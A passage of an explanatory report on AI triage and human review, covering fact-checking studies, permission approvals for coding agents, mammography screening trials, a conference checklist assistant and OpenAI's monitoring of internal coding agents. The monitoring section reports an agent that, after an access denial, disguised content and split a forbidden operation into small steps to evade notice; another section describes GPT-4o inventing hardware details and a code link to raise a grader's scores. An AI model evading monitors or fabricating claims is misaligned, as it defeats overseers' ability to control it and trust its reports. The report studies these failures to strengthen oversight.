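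Xu and colleagues also tried two kinds of help on these items. In the first, people saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Their accuracy rose to 38.3%, barely above the model's. The gain was 17.4 points on items the model got right and 5.3 points on items it got wrong, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. People tended to choose the first answer even when the second was correct.

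In the second, the model split each item into an average of nine smaller questions and passed about a fifth of them to people. Accuracy rose by 25 points on the questions about long texts, fell by 42 points on graduate-level science and did not change on any of the deception sets. These figures are rough because each set had only about 15 test items on average.

The failure on deception shows how a checklist can omit the most important question. For a conversation about gardening, the model wrote questions about the gardening advice but none about whether the AI giving it was behaving suspiciously. People could answer every question correctly without anyone considering the AI's behavior.

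### Doubting the machine and working less because of it

DeepMind's participants trusted the model too much when they saw its verdicts, but people in another fact-checking experiment trusted GPT-4o too little. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026) reports the experiment, in which 1,501 people each judged 30 statements based on Wikipedia. Each statement came with a link to a Google search and GPT-4o's probability that the statement was true. The researchers had adjusted these probabilities so that, for example, about 80% of the statements marked 80% were true. Participants earned 35 cents for each correct answer.

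The participants were right 73.5% of the time, about as often as if they had always followed the model. When the model's probability was near 50%, they were right about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if they had followed it. But when its probability was below 33% or above 69%, they would have been right more often had they always followed it.

People also worked less when the model was confident, spending about 40% less time on a statement it rated as certain to be true than on one it rated at 50%. It seems odd that people would put in less effort because of a prediction and then fail to follow it.

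Both can be true because people decide how long to search separately from how much weight to give what they find. Someone who sees a confident prediction may search only briefly, find one doubtful detail and treat it as decisive. Statements that participants called certainly false were true 29% of the time.

The researchers estimated that participants gave the model's prediction a weight of 0.8 and their own evidence a weight of 1.6, where 1 is correct. For example, the model might rate a statement 80% likely to be true, which is odds of 4 to 1, while a quick search favours "false" by 2.5 to 1. Weighted correctly, the combined evidence favours "true" by 1.6 to 1. Applying the participants' weights means raising each set of odds to the corresponding power, which gives about 3 to 1 for "true" from the model and 4.3 to 1 for "false" from the search, so the person overrules the model and answers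 "false".

Overconfidence caused most of the loss in accuracy. Correcting it would have raised accuracy by an estimated 1.7 points, while correcting the slight neglect of the model's prediction would have added 0.1. The reduced effort had little effect, except on statements the model rated as probably false, where people's own judgment became about 2.7 points less accurate.

Professionals may make different errors. In a 2023 study, Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists gave an AI prediction a weight of only 0.26, but weighted their own reading fairly accurately, at 0.87. The researchers suggest that experts know their own abilities but distrust outside advice. If that holds for lawyers or safety reviewers, they might dismiss many true flags, which would lower c in the break-even formula.

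The conflict with the DeepMind study is smaller than it looks. Jain and colleagues count people as over-relying on the model when they do worse than unaided people on the sentences it got wrong. Even an ideal user would show some over-reliance by this measure, because anyone who follows advice that is usually right will be wrong when the advice is wrong. The two experiments also tested people on different parts of the confidence range. DeepMind's participants too often followed verdicts that were right only 60.5% of the time, while Agarwal and colleagues' participants too seldom followed the model when it was confident and they had good reason to follow it. In both cases, people seem to have trusted the machine a moderate amount, regardless of how reliable it was.

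### What confidence signals cost

In a second experiment, about 2,000 people judged statements under five arrangements. The times below are averages over all statements, including those the model decided alone, on which people spent no time.

| Arrangement | Accuracy | Seconds of people's time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People decide unaided | 68.9% | 48 |
| People see the model's probability | 72.3% | 45 |
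| People see one of three probability levels | 72.5% | 45 |
| Model decides confident cases, people decide the rest unaided | 74.7% | 16 |
| Model decides confident cases, people see its probability on the rest | 74.9% | 20 |

When people made every decision, seeing the model's probability improved their accuracy by about 3.5 points and saved a little time. A rough three-level signal worked as well as an exact figure, so a checklist tool could mark its flags as likely, uncertain or unlikely without losing much. Once the model decided the cases it was confident about, showing people its probability on the rest made no significant difference.

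The arrangement that used the least time gave people no chance to catch the model's confident mistakes. It does better on average accuracy because participants would have introduced more errors than they removed in the cases where the model was confident. It would be harder to justify for a safety report, where one confident mistake about a dangerous capability could outweigh many correct answers.

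Better models reduce the benefit of human review further, at least on this measure. In the latest version of their paper, Agarwal and colleagues estimate the results for GPT-5.6 Sol with web access, which was correct on 86.4% of the statements. The best arrangement would still send 13.9% of statements to people but would raise accuracy only to 86.7%. If people saw Sol's probability and made every decision themselves, accuracy would fall to 83.0%.

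These estimates involved no new participants, so they assume that people would respond to Sol as they did to a much weaker model. The researchers checked 20 of Sol's apparent errors by hand and found that 12 came from a wrong or ambiguous label in the answer key. The comparison may therefore understate Sol's accuracy, and we can learn little from it about material without a reliable answer key.

### Judging before seeing the answer

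Another remedy is to have people commit to an answer before they see the machine's. Jain and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues in which such measures reduced over-reliance, but did not test the idea themselves.

Agarwal and colleagues also did not test asking people for their judgment before showing them the model's probability. They estimated that an ideal formula combining each person's assessment with the model's probability would be 75.3% accurate. That is hardly better than the 74.9% reached when the model decided the cases it was confident about and people saw its probability on the rest. They conclude that asking people first would add almost nothing. But the assessments they used came from people who had already seen the model's probability. Judgments made beforehand might contain more independent information, so this is weak evidence against asking people first.

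The extra time is easier to estimate. In the fact-checking experiment, an unaided judgment took about 48 seconds. A person who judges first would need that long plus time to consider the model's answer, so the model's help would no longer save time.

Having reviewers answer before they see the model's answer would take far more work when they are checking for missing content in a long document, because they might have to search the whole text, which triage was meant to avoid. A team could use this method only for the two or three items where a wrong clearance would do the most harm, and show reviewers the model's answer from the start on the others.

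## Experiments on people who approve the work of AI agents

Whether triage finds more problems depends on h₀, the share of problems a person would find without it. Some of the most direct evidence on h₀ comes from people who supervise AI agents, programs that run commands, edit files and send messages on a user's behalf. Many agents ask for permission before each step that could do harm, and the request usually looks the same whether the step is safe or dangerous. Dangerous requests are also rare, and psychologists knew long before AI agents existed that people are bad at finding rare things.

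### Rare problems are easy to miss

In 2005, Wolfe and colleagues had people search pictures for a target and varied how many of the pictures contained one. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one and 30% when one in a hundred did. Psychologists call this higher miss rate for rare targets the low-prevalence effect.

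Specialists also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 breast X-rays with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months, so that only about 1% of the X-rays showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 X-rays in a session where half showed cancer, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed during screening. The second session was clearly an experiment, so the two settings differed in more than prevalence, but one would expect radiologists to take more care with real patients.

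Rarity seems to affect people's willingness to report a target more than their ability to detect it. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found a large shift towards answering "absent", but no reliable loss of the ability to tell targets from everything else. The shift was larger when people were told after every picture whether they had been right, perhaps because the feedback kept confirming that nothing was there. Someone who approves 50 commands and sees nothing go wrong gets much the same feedback. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, so selective publication may have inflated the average.

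Other researchers emphasize boredom and haste more. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, regularly interrupted 60 people during 1,420 searches to ask whether they were thinking about the task. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the effect of low prevalence. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that people often knew they had just seen a target but had answered too quickly, and that they corrected the mistake when they had the chance. A person who approves an agent's request to delete files has no chance to correct the mistake if the files are deleted immediately.

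Each individual kind of problem can also be rare. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a luggage-screening game in which players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. All of this evidence comes from pictures, and people may perform differently when they read commands or reports.

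### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a large experiment with commands. In the auto mode of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, a classifier replaces most permission requests by letting safe actions run and blocking risky ones.

A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission request displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text was changed, so approving it did no harm. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%).

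| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. If their errors had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it allowed, instead of six. Stopping a command whenever the tester refused it or the classifier blocked it would have raised the share caught from 89.0%, with the classifier alone, to 89.6%. To catch those six extra commands, people would have had to answer every permission request in 1,053 sessions.

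In the mammography study by Alberdi and colleagues, readers may have been less careful when the software flagged nothing. That cannot explain why Anthropic's testers caught only 5%, because they never saw the classifier's verdict. The commands that the classifier missed were probably harder for people to recognise too. Reviewers who know that a model has already cleared something might catch even fewer than 5%.

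With an unaided detection rate as low as 13.6%, almost any triage layer would help. If users confirmed 85% of a model's true flags, as in the earlier break-even example, and caught 5% of what it missed, the model would need a sensitivity of only about 11% to match people working alone.

The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people. Those who had answered 50 requests may have included more people who click quickly.

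Anthropic sells the product that did better, and it published these figures to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The testers were not working on their own code, and developers with something to lose might read more carefully. Each session had only one planted command, so the experiment cannot show whether people become more alert after catching one. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers refused or how many different dangerous commands it used. If it used only a few, the classifier's 116 misses may be one or two commands repeated.

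The design also removed much of an advantage that people have over a classifier, which is knowing what they meant by their instructions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user who asked Claude to tidy up a code change knows whether that included overwriting the project's history, but a tester with an assigned task has much less basis for judging. Anthropic concedes that switching to the classifier is arguably a step backwards for people who already check every action carefully.

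### Single commands and whole plans

Claude Code users reject 3% of permission requests for single actions, but they reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. Most commands are safe, so even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them, and the 3% alone doesn't show that users are careless. Users may also reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they detect bad plans. It suggests, however, that people engage with plans, whereas Anthropic's testers seldom engaged with commands.

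One likely reason is that people know what they want from a job and can compare a plan with it. A command such as "python3 setup.py" looks routine but runs whatever the script contains. That example comes from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports of agents damaging files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched off permission requests, and in 31, the user had approved a request that did not make its effect clear. Some cases involved both.

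*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveyed 15 systems that ask for approval and found that most still ask about each command or call. Devin, a coding agent, instead asks about the plan and then about the finished code change.

The contrast between 3% and 39% is a reason to send people fewer, larger decisions and leave most single commands to a classifier. For the safety report described earlier, a person might judge whether the planned tests could answer the question at all, while the model checks that each required number is present. The smaller checks are still needed after a person approves the plan, because an agent can carry out a sensible plan with a destructive command.

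A long record of approvals is also poor evidence that the actions were safe. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving. A team that uses reviewers' decisions to improve its checklist could copy those habits.

When a person has to judge a single action, more information helps. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers each judged 12 agent actions, half of them unsafe. In one example, a user tells the agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient is correct and the file name is harmless, but the file contains the raw invoices.

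| What the volunteers saw | Unsafe actions refused | Safe actions refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details as well | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's instructions and a log of earlier steps as well | 67.5% | 12.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the action's consequence | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33 seconds |

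Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Arranging those facts around the consequence may have helped further, but that difference could be due to chance.

Even with the shortest description, the volunteers refused 45% of unsafe actions, more than three times the rate of Anthropic's testers, although Anthropic had chosen clearly dangerous commands. The tasks and people differed, but the share of unsafe actions probably matters too. Half of the actions the volunteers saw were unsafe, and judging them was the whole job, so the volunteers had good reason to look closely. A company that tests its reviewers this way could badly overestimate how many unsafe actions they catch at work.

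*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested something closer to triage, in which a model chose the actions that a person would judge. In the study, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages. People who judged every action blocked 59.6% of these seven. In another group, the model allowed eight actions and sent the other ten, including all seven of these, to the person. That group blocked 53.9% of the seven.

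The model's sensitivity was therefore perfect, but people with its help blocked no more than people without it. The six-point gap between the groups may be due to chance. The requests had the same wording in both groups and did not explain why the model had sent them, so they gave people no extra help in judging. The model was still useful because it reduced the number of requests from 18 to 10 and the average time from 142 to 120 seconds.

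A third group wrote standing rules in advance and blocked only about 40% of the overreach. Its members chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved most of the overreach when asked. Some of those approvals may have been reasonable. Even in the group that judged everything, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, a call that went beyond the task but that many people would not mind.

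### Work that has passed its checks

People who review finished work have more time and more to examine, but they can still miss most of the hidden problems. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 programmers each complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed an automatic check in two, and had a silent defect in the other two, meaning that it was wrong but passed the check. The instructions included a warning that the check covered only basic functionality.

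The programmers fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 misses (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. The share of defects fixed ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so a different choice of defects could have given a very different average. In addition, two thirds of the tasks began with faulty code, a far higher share than a programmer should expect at work.

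In most cases where programmers missed the defect, they had checked the agent's work. In 65 of the 71 cases, the programmer did more than run the automatic check, but in 23 of those the extra checking was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In one task, the agent's billing code ignored refunds. A test with a charge and an equal refund would reveal this, because the total should be zero, but a test with a cancelled charge would not. Programmers produced evidence that could expose the defect in 35 cases, but in five of those they did not realise what it meant.

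A passed check probably makes people less careful. One programmer said that when the tests and the check passed, "I assumed the solution was correct." But the experiment cannot measure this effect, because nobody reviewed the same silent defects without a check. The visible failures can't serve as the comparison, because they were cruder defects, such as returning no result at all, and a comment pointed them out.

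A clearance in checklist review could have the same effect as a passed check, especially when it summarises 28 favourable answers. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that tools could clarify what a passed check shows and highlight the requirements it doesn't test. A checklist tool could at least show, beside each cleared section, the questions used to review it, so that a reviewer can see what hasn't been checked.

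Visible failures may make people more careful for a short time. Programmers caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a failed check, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the failed check and the defect. Those 11 tasks came from six people, and the difference was barely significant (p = 0.046), so one more catch might have made it non-significant. Over the whole experiment, programmers caught roughly 40% of silent defects whether or not they had already seen a visible failure.

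Learning about their own mistakes may have helped more. After the programmers had finished three tasks, the researchers showed them how well their solutions had done. The programmers then fixed 51% of silent defects, up from 28%. They checked about as often as before, but more of their checks targeted the requirements. Practice could explain part of the increase.

A team could give reviewers regular reminders by planting known problems in the material they read. Many countries require airports to do this by projecting images of weapons into luggage scans. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested this by mixing 50 planted targets into 250 searches in which real targets were rare, and telling people afterwards where each planted target had been. People found more of the real targets without raising more false alarms. Simpler remedies,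 such as making people wait before they answered, had failed in earlier experiments.

Planted problems would also let a team measure what share of them its reviewers catch. But the improvement was largest for targets that matched the ones planted most often, so if a team planted only dangerous deletions, its reviewers might not get much better at noticing leaks of private data.

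## Results from triage systems in use

Unlike researchers who plant problems, an organisation that uses triage in its daily work has no list of the problems its system should find, so it needs another way to learn what the system missed. Breast screening programmes have one, because an overlooked cancer is usually discovered eventually. The software they use is an image model rather than a language model, but researchers have tested it in a randomised trial.

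### A trial with 106,000 women

In most European screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram, or breast X-ray. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether software could select which images need a second reader. It randomly assigned women to standard double reading or to AI-supported reading, in which one radiologist read the images that the software rated as low risk and two read those it rated as high risk. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) summarises the trial's results for all 105,934 women.

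| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers that surfaced between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Reading work fell by 44%. If every reading counts equally, almost nine in ten images must have had only one reader.

Specificity was the same in both groups, so radiologists did not find the extra cancers by calling back a larger share of healthy women. Among the first 80,033 women, radiologists called back 2.2% with AI support and 2.0% without it, and the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups.

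The second row of the table measures misses. An interval cancer is one found after a clear result and before the next screening. Some interval cancers were visible on the earlier images, and others grew afterwards. Randomisation should make those that grew afterwards about equally common in both groups, so a real difference between the groups would reflect misses. The count also includes women whose images the software rated as low risk, so it provides much of the information that an audit of cleared images would, without anyone rereading them.

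Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI support, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a 35% decrease to an 18% increase. The trial is therefore good evidence that missed cancers did not rise much, but only weak evidence that they fell.

Most of the improvement in sensitivity comes from the additional cancers found at screening. With about 53,000 women in each group, the rates imply that radiologists found about 339 cancers with AI support and 265 without it, and that there were about 82 interval cancers with AI support and 93 without it. That is 74 more cancers found at screening and 11 fewer interval cancers. Sensitivity would have risen to about 78% even if the number of interval cancers had not changed.

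Two randomised groups of this size should contain similar numbers of cancers, yet about 63 more were found in the AI group. Chance may explain some of the difference. Some of the extra cancers may be slow-growing ones whose counterparts in the standard group are still undetected, in which case double reading misses more cancers than its 73.8% sensitivity suggests. Some may also be overdiagnosed, meaning they would never have caused harm. MASAI did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

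A radiologist still read every image in the MASAI trial, so the trial supports removing the second reader for low-risk images, which is a much smaller step than leaving those images unread. In the break-even formula, h₁ stayed high because a radiologist could still catch a cancer that the software had rated as low risk. The trial also tested AI support as a package, so it cannot show how much of the gain came from sorting the images rather than from other information the software gave the radiologists.

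There are good reasons to keep the human reader. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) combined nine studies of software working alone and found a sensitivity of 73.3% and a specificity of 92.4%. At that specificity, the software would raise 76 false alarms per 1,000 healthy women, compared with 15 in either group of the Swedish trial. The comparison is rough because the studies covered different populations. The studies also varied so much that Ciurescu and colleagues think each screening programme must test the software locally before using it.

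Guidelines have started to follow the trial. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (Bertolaccini, La Vecchia and colleagues, 2026) reports that an Italian panel now suggests using AI to decide whether one or two readers examine each mammogram.

### Germany's screening programme

The German PRAIM study was much larger than MASAI but did not randomise participants. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covered 461,818 women at 12 screening sites. For 260,739 of them, at least one radiologist used the AI software. Staff at Vara, which makes the software, took part in the study.

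The software tagged examinations it classified as clearly normal, which were 59% of those in the AI group. It also raised an alert on the most suspicious 1.5%, but only after the radiologist had judged the examination to be normal. Radiologists therefore committed to an answer before seeing the alert, the remedy that was largely untested in earlier experiments.

Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and changed their minds on 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues say these cancers would otherwise have been missed, although the other radiologist might have caught some of them. In the remaining 1,156 cases, the radiologist overruled the software, and the study had not followed the women long enough to show how often that was a mistake.

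After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it. They called back slightly fewer women, 37.4 per 1,000 compared with 38.3.

The study also recorded what people found in examinations the software had cleared. The software processed every examination, including those in the comparison group, where radiologists wrote their reports without using it.

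| Examinations tagged normal | AI group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Women called back | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |
| Cancers found per 10,000 examinations | 1.3 | 2.3 |

Radiologists in the AI group found cancers in examinations tagged normal at little more than half the rate of the comparison group. Complacency would produce such a gap, and they did read these examinations quickly, typically spending 16 seconds on each, compared with 30 seconds on an examination with no tag. But they called back slightly more of these women than the comparison group did, which would be unexpected if they were complacent. There were so few cancers that the gap could also be due to chance. Even if complacency explained the whole gap, it would account for about 16 missed cancers, far fewer than the 204 found after the alerts.

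At an average of 39 seconds each, reading all 154,891 examinations tagged normal once takes about 1,680 hours, or 84 hours for each of the 20 cancers. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read these examinations, reading work would have fallen by 57% and call-backs by 15%. Radiologists would still have found 16.7% more cancers than the comparison group, compared with 17.6% more in the actual study.

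That calculation is the best evidence so far that ignoring cleared material can be reasonable. In the comparison group, the software tagged only 25 of the 1,202 detected cancers as normal, so it would have passed 98% of them on to a radiologist. These figures exclude cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed. Those cancers would be missed under either arrangement, so they hardly affect the choice between the two, but their absence from the figures means the software's true sensitivity is unknown.

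### What PRAIM cannot settle

Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI software. Some used it for the examinations tagged normal and then returned to their usual software for the rest, which put more of the cancers in the comparison group.

The uncorrected detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000, so more than half of the reported gain comes from the statistical correction. Eisemann and colleagues tested the correction by looking for an effect where none should exist, and found almost none. This is reassuring, but it cannot rule out all bias from differences that the researchers did not record.

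Ciurescu and colleagues see a wider pattern of this kind. They note that non-randomised studies report larger and more precise gains (22% when pooled) than randomised and paired trials do (13%), as one would expect if the choice of cases distorted the results. But this is not strong evidence of bias, because the estimate for the trials is very uncertain, and MASAI, the randomised trial among them, found a gain of 29%.

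PRAIM also had no results for interval cancers, so it cannot show whether finding more cancers at screening led to fewer appearing later. Screening found one additional cancer per 1,000 women, and about 60% of these additional cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form confined to the milk ducts that may never cause harm. A checklist can have a similar problem if it mostly finds real faults that nobody needed to fix.

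Neither study shows how years of use affect the readers. In a before-and-after study of colonoscopy that Sánchez cites, doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before their clinics began using AI routinely, and in 22.4% afterwards. Some other change may explain the drop. But if relying on AI does weaken people's skills, h₀ falls, and triage will look better simply because the unaided reviewer has become worse.

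Sánchez also describes a tool that hospitals were already using to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Researchers who tested it independently found a problem that routine use had not revealed. The tool gave a patient with sepsis a higher score than a patient without it only 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### A checklist assistant for researchers

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, held an early field trial of checklist review in 2024. Authors who submit a paper must answer 15 questions, such as whether the paper reports error bars, and justify each answer. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that authors could use to check their answers before submission, without reviewers seeing the results. The assistant gave GPT-4 one question at a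 time, along with the author's answer, the justification and the paper.

The assistant processed 234 submissions, including some resubmissions of the same paper. It flagged at least 8 of the 15 checklist items for improvement in every submission, and 12 or more in over half of them. A rule requiring a pass on every item would have failed every paper. Used for triage, the assistant would have sent most of each checklist to a person.

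Part of this strictness came from how the team displayed the results. The model could label a problem minor or critical, but the team worried that the model was too harsh and showed both as "needs improvement". GPT-4 is also very old now, so the trial is poor evidence of how many flags a current model would raise.

Of the 63 authors who answered surveys before and after using the assistant, 70% found it useful and 70% planned to make changes. The share who found it useful was about 20 percentage points below the share who had expected to.

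Of 52 responses that described problems, 20 mentioned inaccuracy and 14 mentioned excessive strictness. Authors often complained that the assistant asked for something the paper already contained. In one case, it treated the study as involving human participants because the paper used the word "interpretability".

Satisfaction is a weak measure of detection. Nobody independently checked whether the flags were correct or searched the cleared items for missed problems, so the trial did not measure precision or sensitivity.

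The changes that authors planned also suggest that the assistant improved their checklists more than their research. Of the 35 survey responses that described specific changes, 14 mentioned fuller justifications on the checklist, and only six mentioned adding details about experiments, data or computing.

Authors submitted 40 papers to the assistant a second time after making changes. More than half of the justifications they rewrote at least doubled in length, but few of the assistant's verdicts improved.

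| What the author changed on an item | Verdict improved | Verdict got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the answer nor the justification | 7% | 12% |
| The justification | 13% | 5% |
| The answer | 15% | 2% |

The first row shows that the verdict changed 19% of the time even on items the author left unchanged. Some authors may have edited the paper itself, but three complained that resubmitting identical material produced different feedback.

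### Invented justifications

Goldberg and colleagues then tested whether an author could raise the assistant's scores without improving the paper. They had GPT-4o rewrite the justifications, giving it three attempts and the assistant's feedback after each one. Scores rose on 14 of the 15 items, although the papers had not changed.

Some of the new justifications were false. GPT-4o described computer hardware that the paper did not mention and made up a web address for the code, and the assistant accepted both. This happened in the researchers' test, and there is no evidence that real authors did the same.

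The weakness arose partly because the assistant received the author's claims about the paper along with the paper itself, and could treat a confident claim as evidence. Requiring a quotation from the paper for every favourable answer would have exposed the invented hardware, unless the author had also put the invention in the paper.

The same risk arises when an AI agent reports on its own work. A checklist model needs the agent's logs to check whether the agent ran a test, because the report shows only that the agent claimed to have run it.

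NeurIPS (2024) said in its summary of the experiment that the assistant could help authors but might be "a poor substitute for human review". In its later work with authors, the conference has kept this help separate from review. Deisenroth, Doshi-Velez and colleagues explain in *NeurIPS Supports Authors with Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT)* that authors could request feedback on 2026 submissions from a Google tool. Only the authors could see the feedback, and it played no part in the review. A separate experiment with AI-assisted reviewing was planned for the same year.

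The Google tool gives general criticism instead of going through a fixed list. After an earlier trial at ICML, another machine-learning conference, 31% of responding authors with experimental results said the feedback had led them to run new experiments. Running new experiments is a more substantial change than writing a longer justification, but this result is also self-reported.

### OpenAI's monitoring of its coding agents

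OpenAI uses triage on a far larger scale to watch the AI agents that write code inside the company. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes how the system worked in March 2026. After each session, GPT-5.4 Thinking read the whole record, including the agent's reasoning and the commands it ran. It looked for behaviour that conflicted with the user's intent or the company's rules, rated its severity, and sent suspicious cases to people.

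In five months, the system covered tens of millions of sessions. It gave no real session its highest severity rating and raised about 1,000 moderate alerts, or roughly seven a day. Staff who were deliberately testing the system caused many of these. If the total was 20 million sessions, it referred about one in 20,000 to people. With so few alerts, staff could investigate each one properly.

Some alerts were clearly useful. In one session, an agent got an "Access is denied" error, then tried to disguise suspicious content and split a forbidden operation into small steps so that no single step would look wrong. It later switched to an approach that respected the restriction. A monitor that judged each command separately could easily have missed the pattern. OpenAI found that its instructions had encouraged the behaviour. Rewriting them made similar incidents less common but did not end them.

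The system had also flagged every case that employees reported through other channels, and it found incidents that nobody had reported. This shows that it was worth running, but it is much weaker evidence about sensitivity, because employees report what they notice, and problems that are obvious to people are probably easier for a model to catch too.

In Anthropic's study with paid testers, estimating the classifier's miss rate only from the commands people refused would have given 4% instead of 11%. The underestimate could be much larger for agents that hide what they are doing, since employees would have little to report.

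The deliberate tests could give a better estimate, but only if OpenAI also counted the tests that raised no alert. In a separate evaluation where an agent tried to sabotage code, the monitor caught every attempt, though Tarre notes that OpenAI considered this evaluation easier than real use in several respects. The company said it could not yet confidently measure how much the monitor missed in ordinary sessions.

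A published random sample of cleared sessions would have provided some evidence about missed problems, but it would have to be very large. Finding no problems in 3,000 cleared sessions would still be compatible with about 20,000 missed problems in 20 million. In addition, less than 0.1% of the traffic was not monitored, which at this scale could include nearly 20,000 sessions, about 20 times the number of alerts.

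By October, OpenAI was using more layers. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated stages before the human response: probes that read a model's internal activity, a model that reviews the session, an agent that investigates, and a further automated investigation. If each stage received only what the previous one had flagged, and caught 95% of the problems it received, only 81% of problems would reach people, because recall multiplies across stages.

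The company says it now also audits current internal traffic to evaluate the system, alongside simulated attacks and tests on recorded incidents. These audits can help fill the gap in the March evidence if they include sessions the monitor cleared. Outside testers from METR and Redwood Research found gaps in the system as it stood on 21 July. Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it has fixed the gaps affecting its production safeguards, but that METR has not checked the fixes.

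### How each system learns what it missed

The three systems differ most in what happens to the material their models clear.

| | MASAI | NeurIPS assistant | OpenAI's monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees cleared material | One radiologist reads every low-risk image | The author, who already believes the answer is right | Nobody routinely, apart from employees using the agents; by October, auditors may see some |
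| How misses come to light | Cancers surface between screenings | No systematic way | Staff reports and deliberate tests; by October, also audits |
| What the researchers randomised | Which women had AI-supported reading | Nothing | Nothing |

The monitor and the checklist assistant have no equivalent of the interval cancer, which is diagnosed between screenings and can reveal a miss. If nobody notices that a paper omits its error bars, nothing later reveals the omission. Some problems with coding agents do surface, for instance when someone looks for a file that an agent deleted. But an agent that weakens a safeguard may leave everything working normally, so the absence of later trouble is poor evidence that the monitor missed nothing.

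Either system could still be tested in a randomised trial. NeurIPS could offer an assistant to a random half of the authors who volunteer, then have blinded graders count the gaps in the submitted papers. Goldberg and colleagues call for randomised experiments. OpenAI would be unwise to leave half of its agents unmonitored, but it could randomly assign a small share of sessions to full human review, regardless of whether the monitor flagged them, and compare the reviewers' findings with the monitor's flags.
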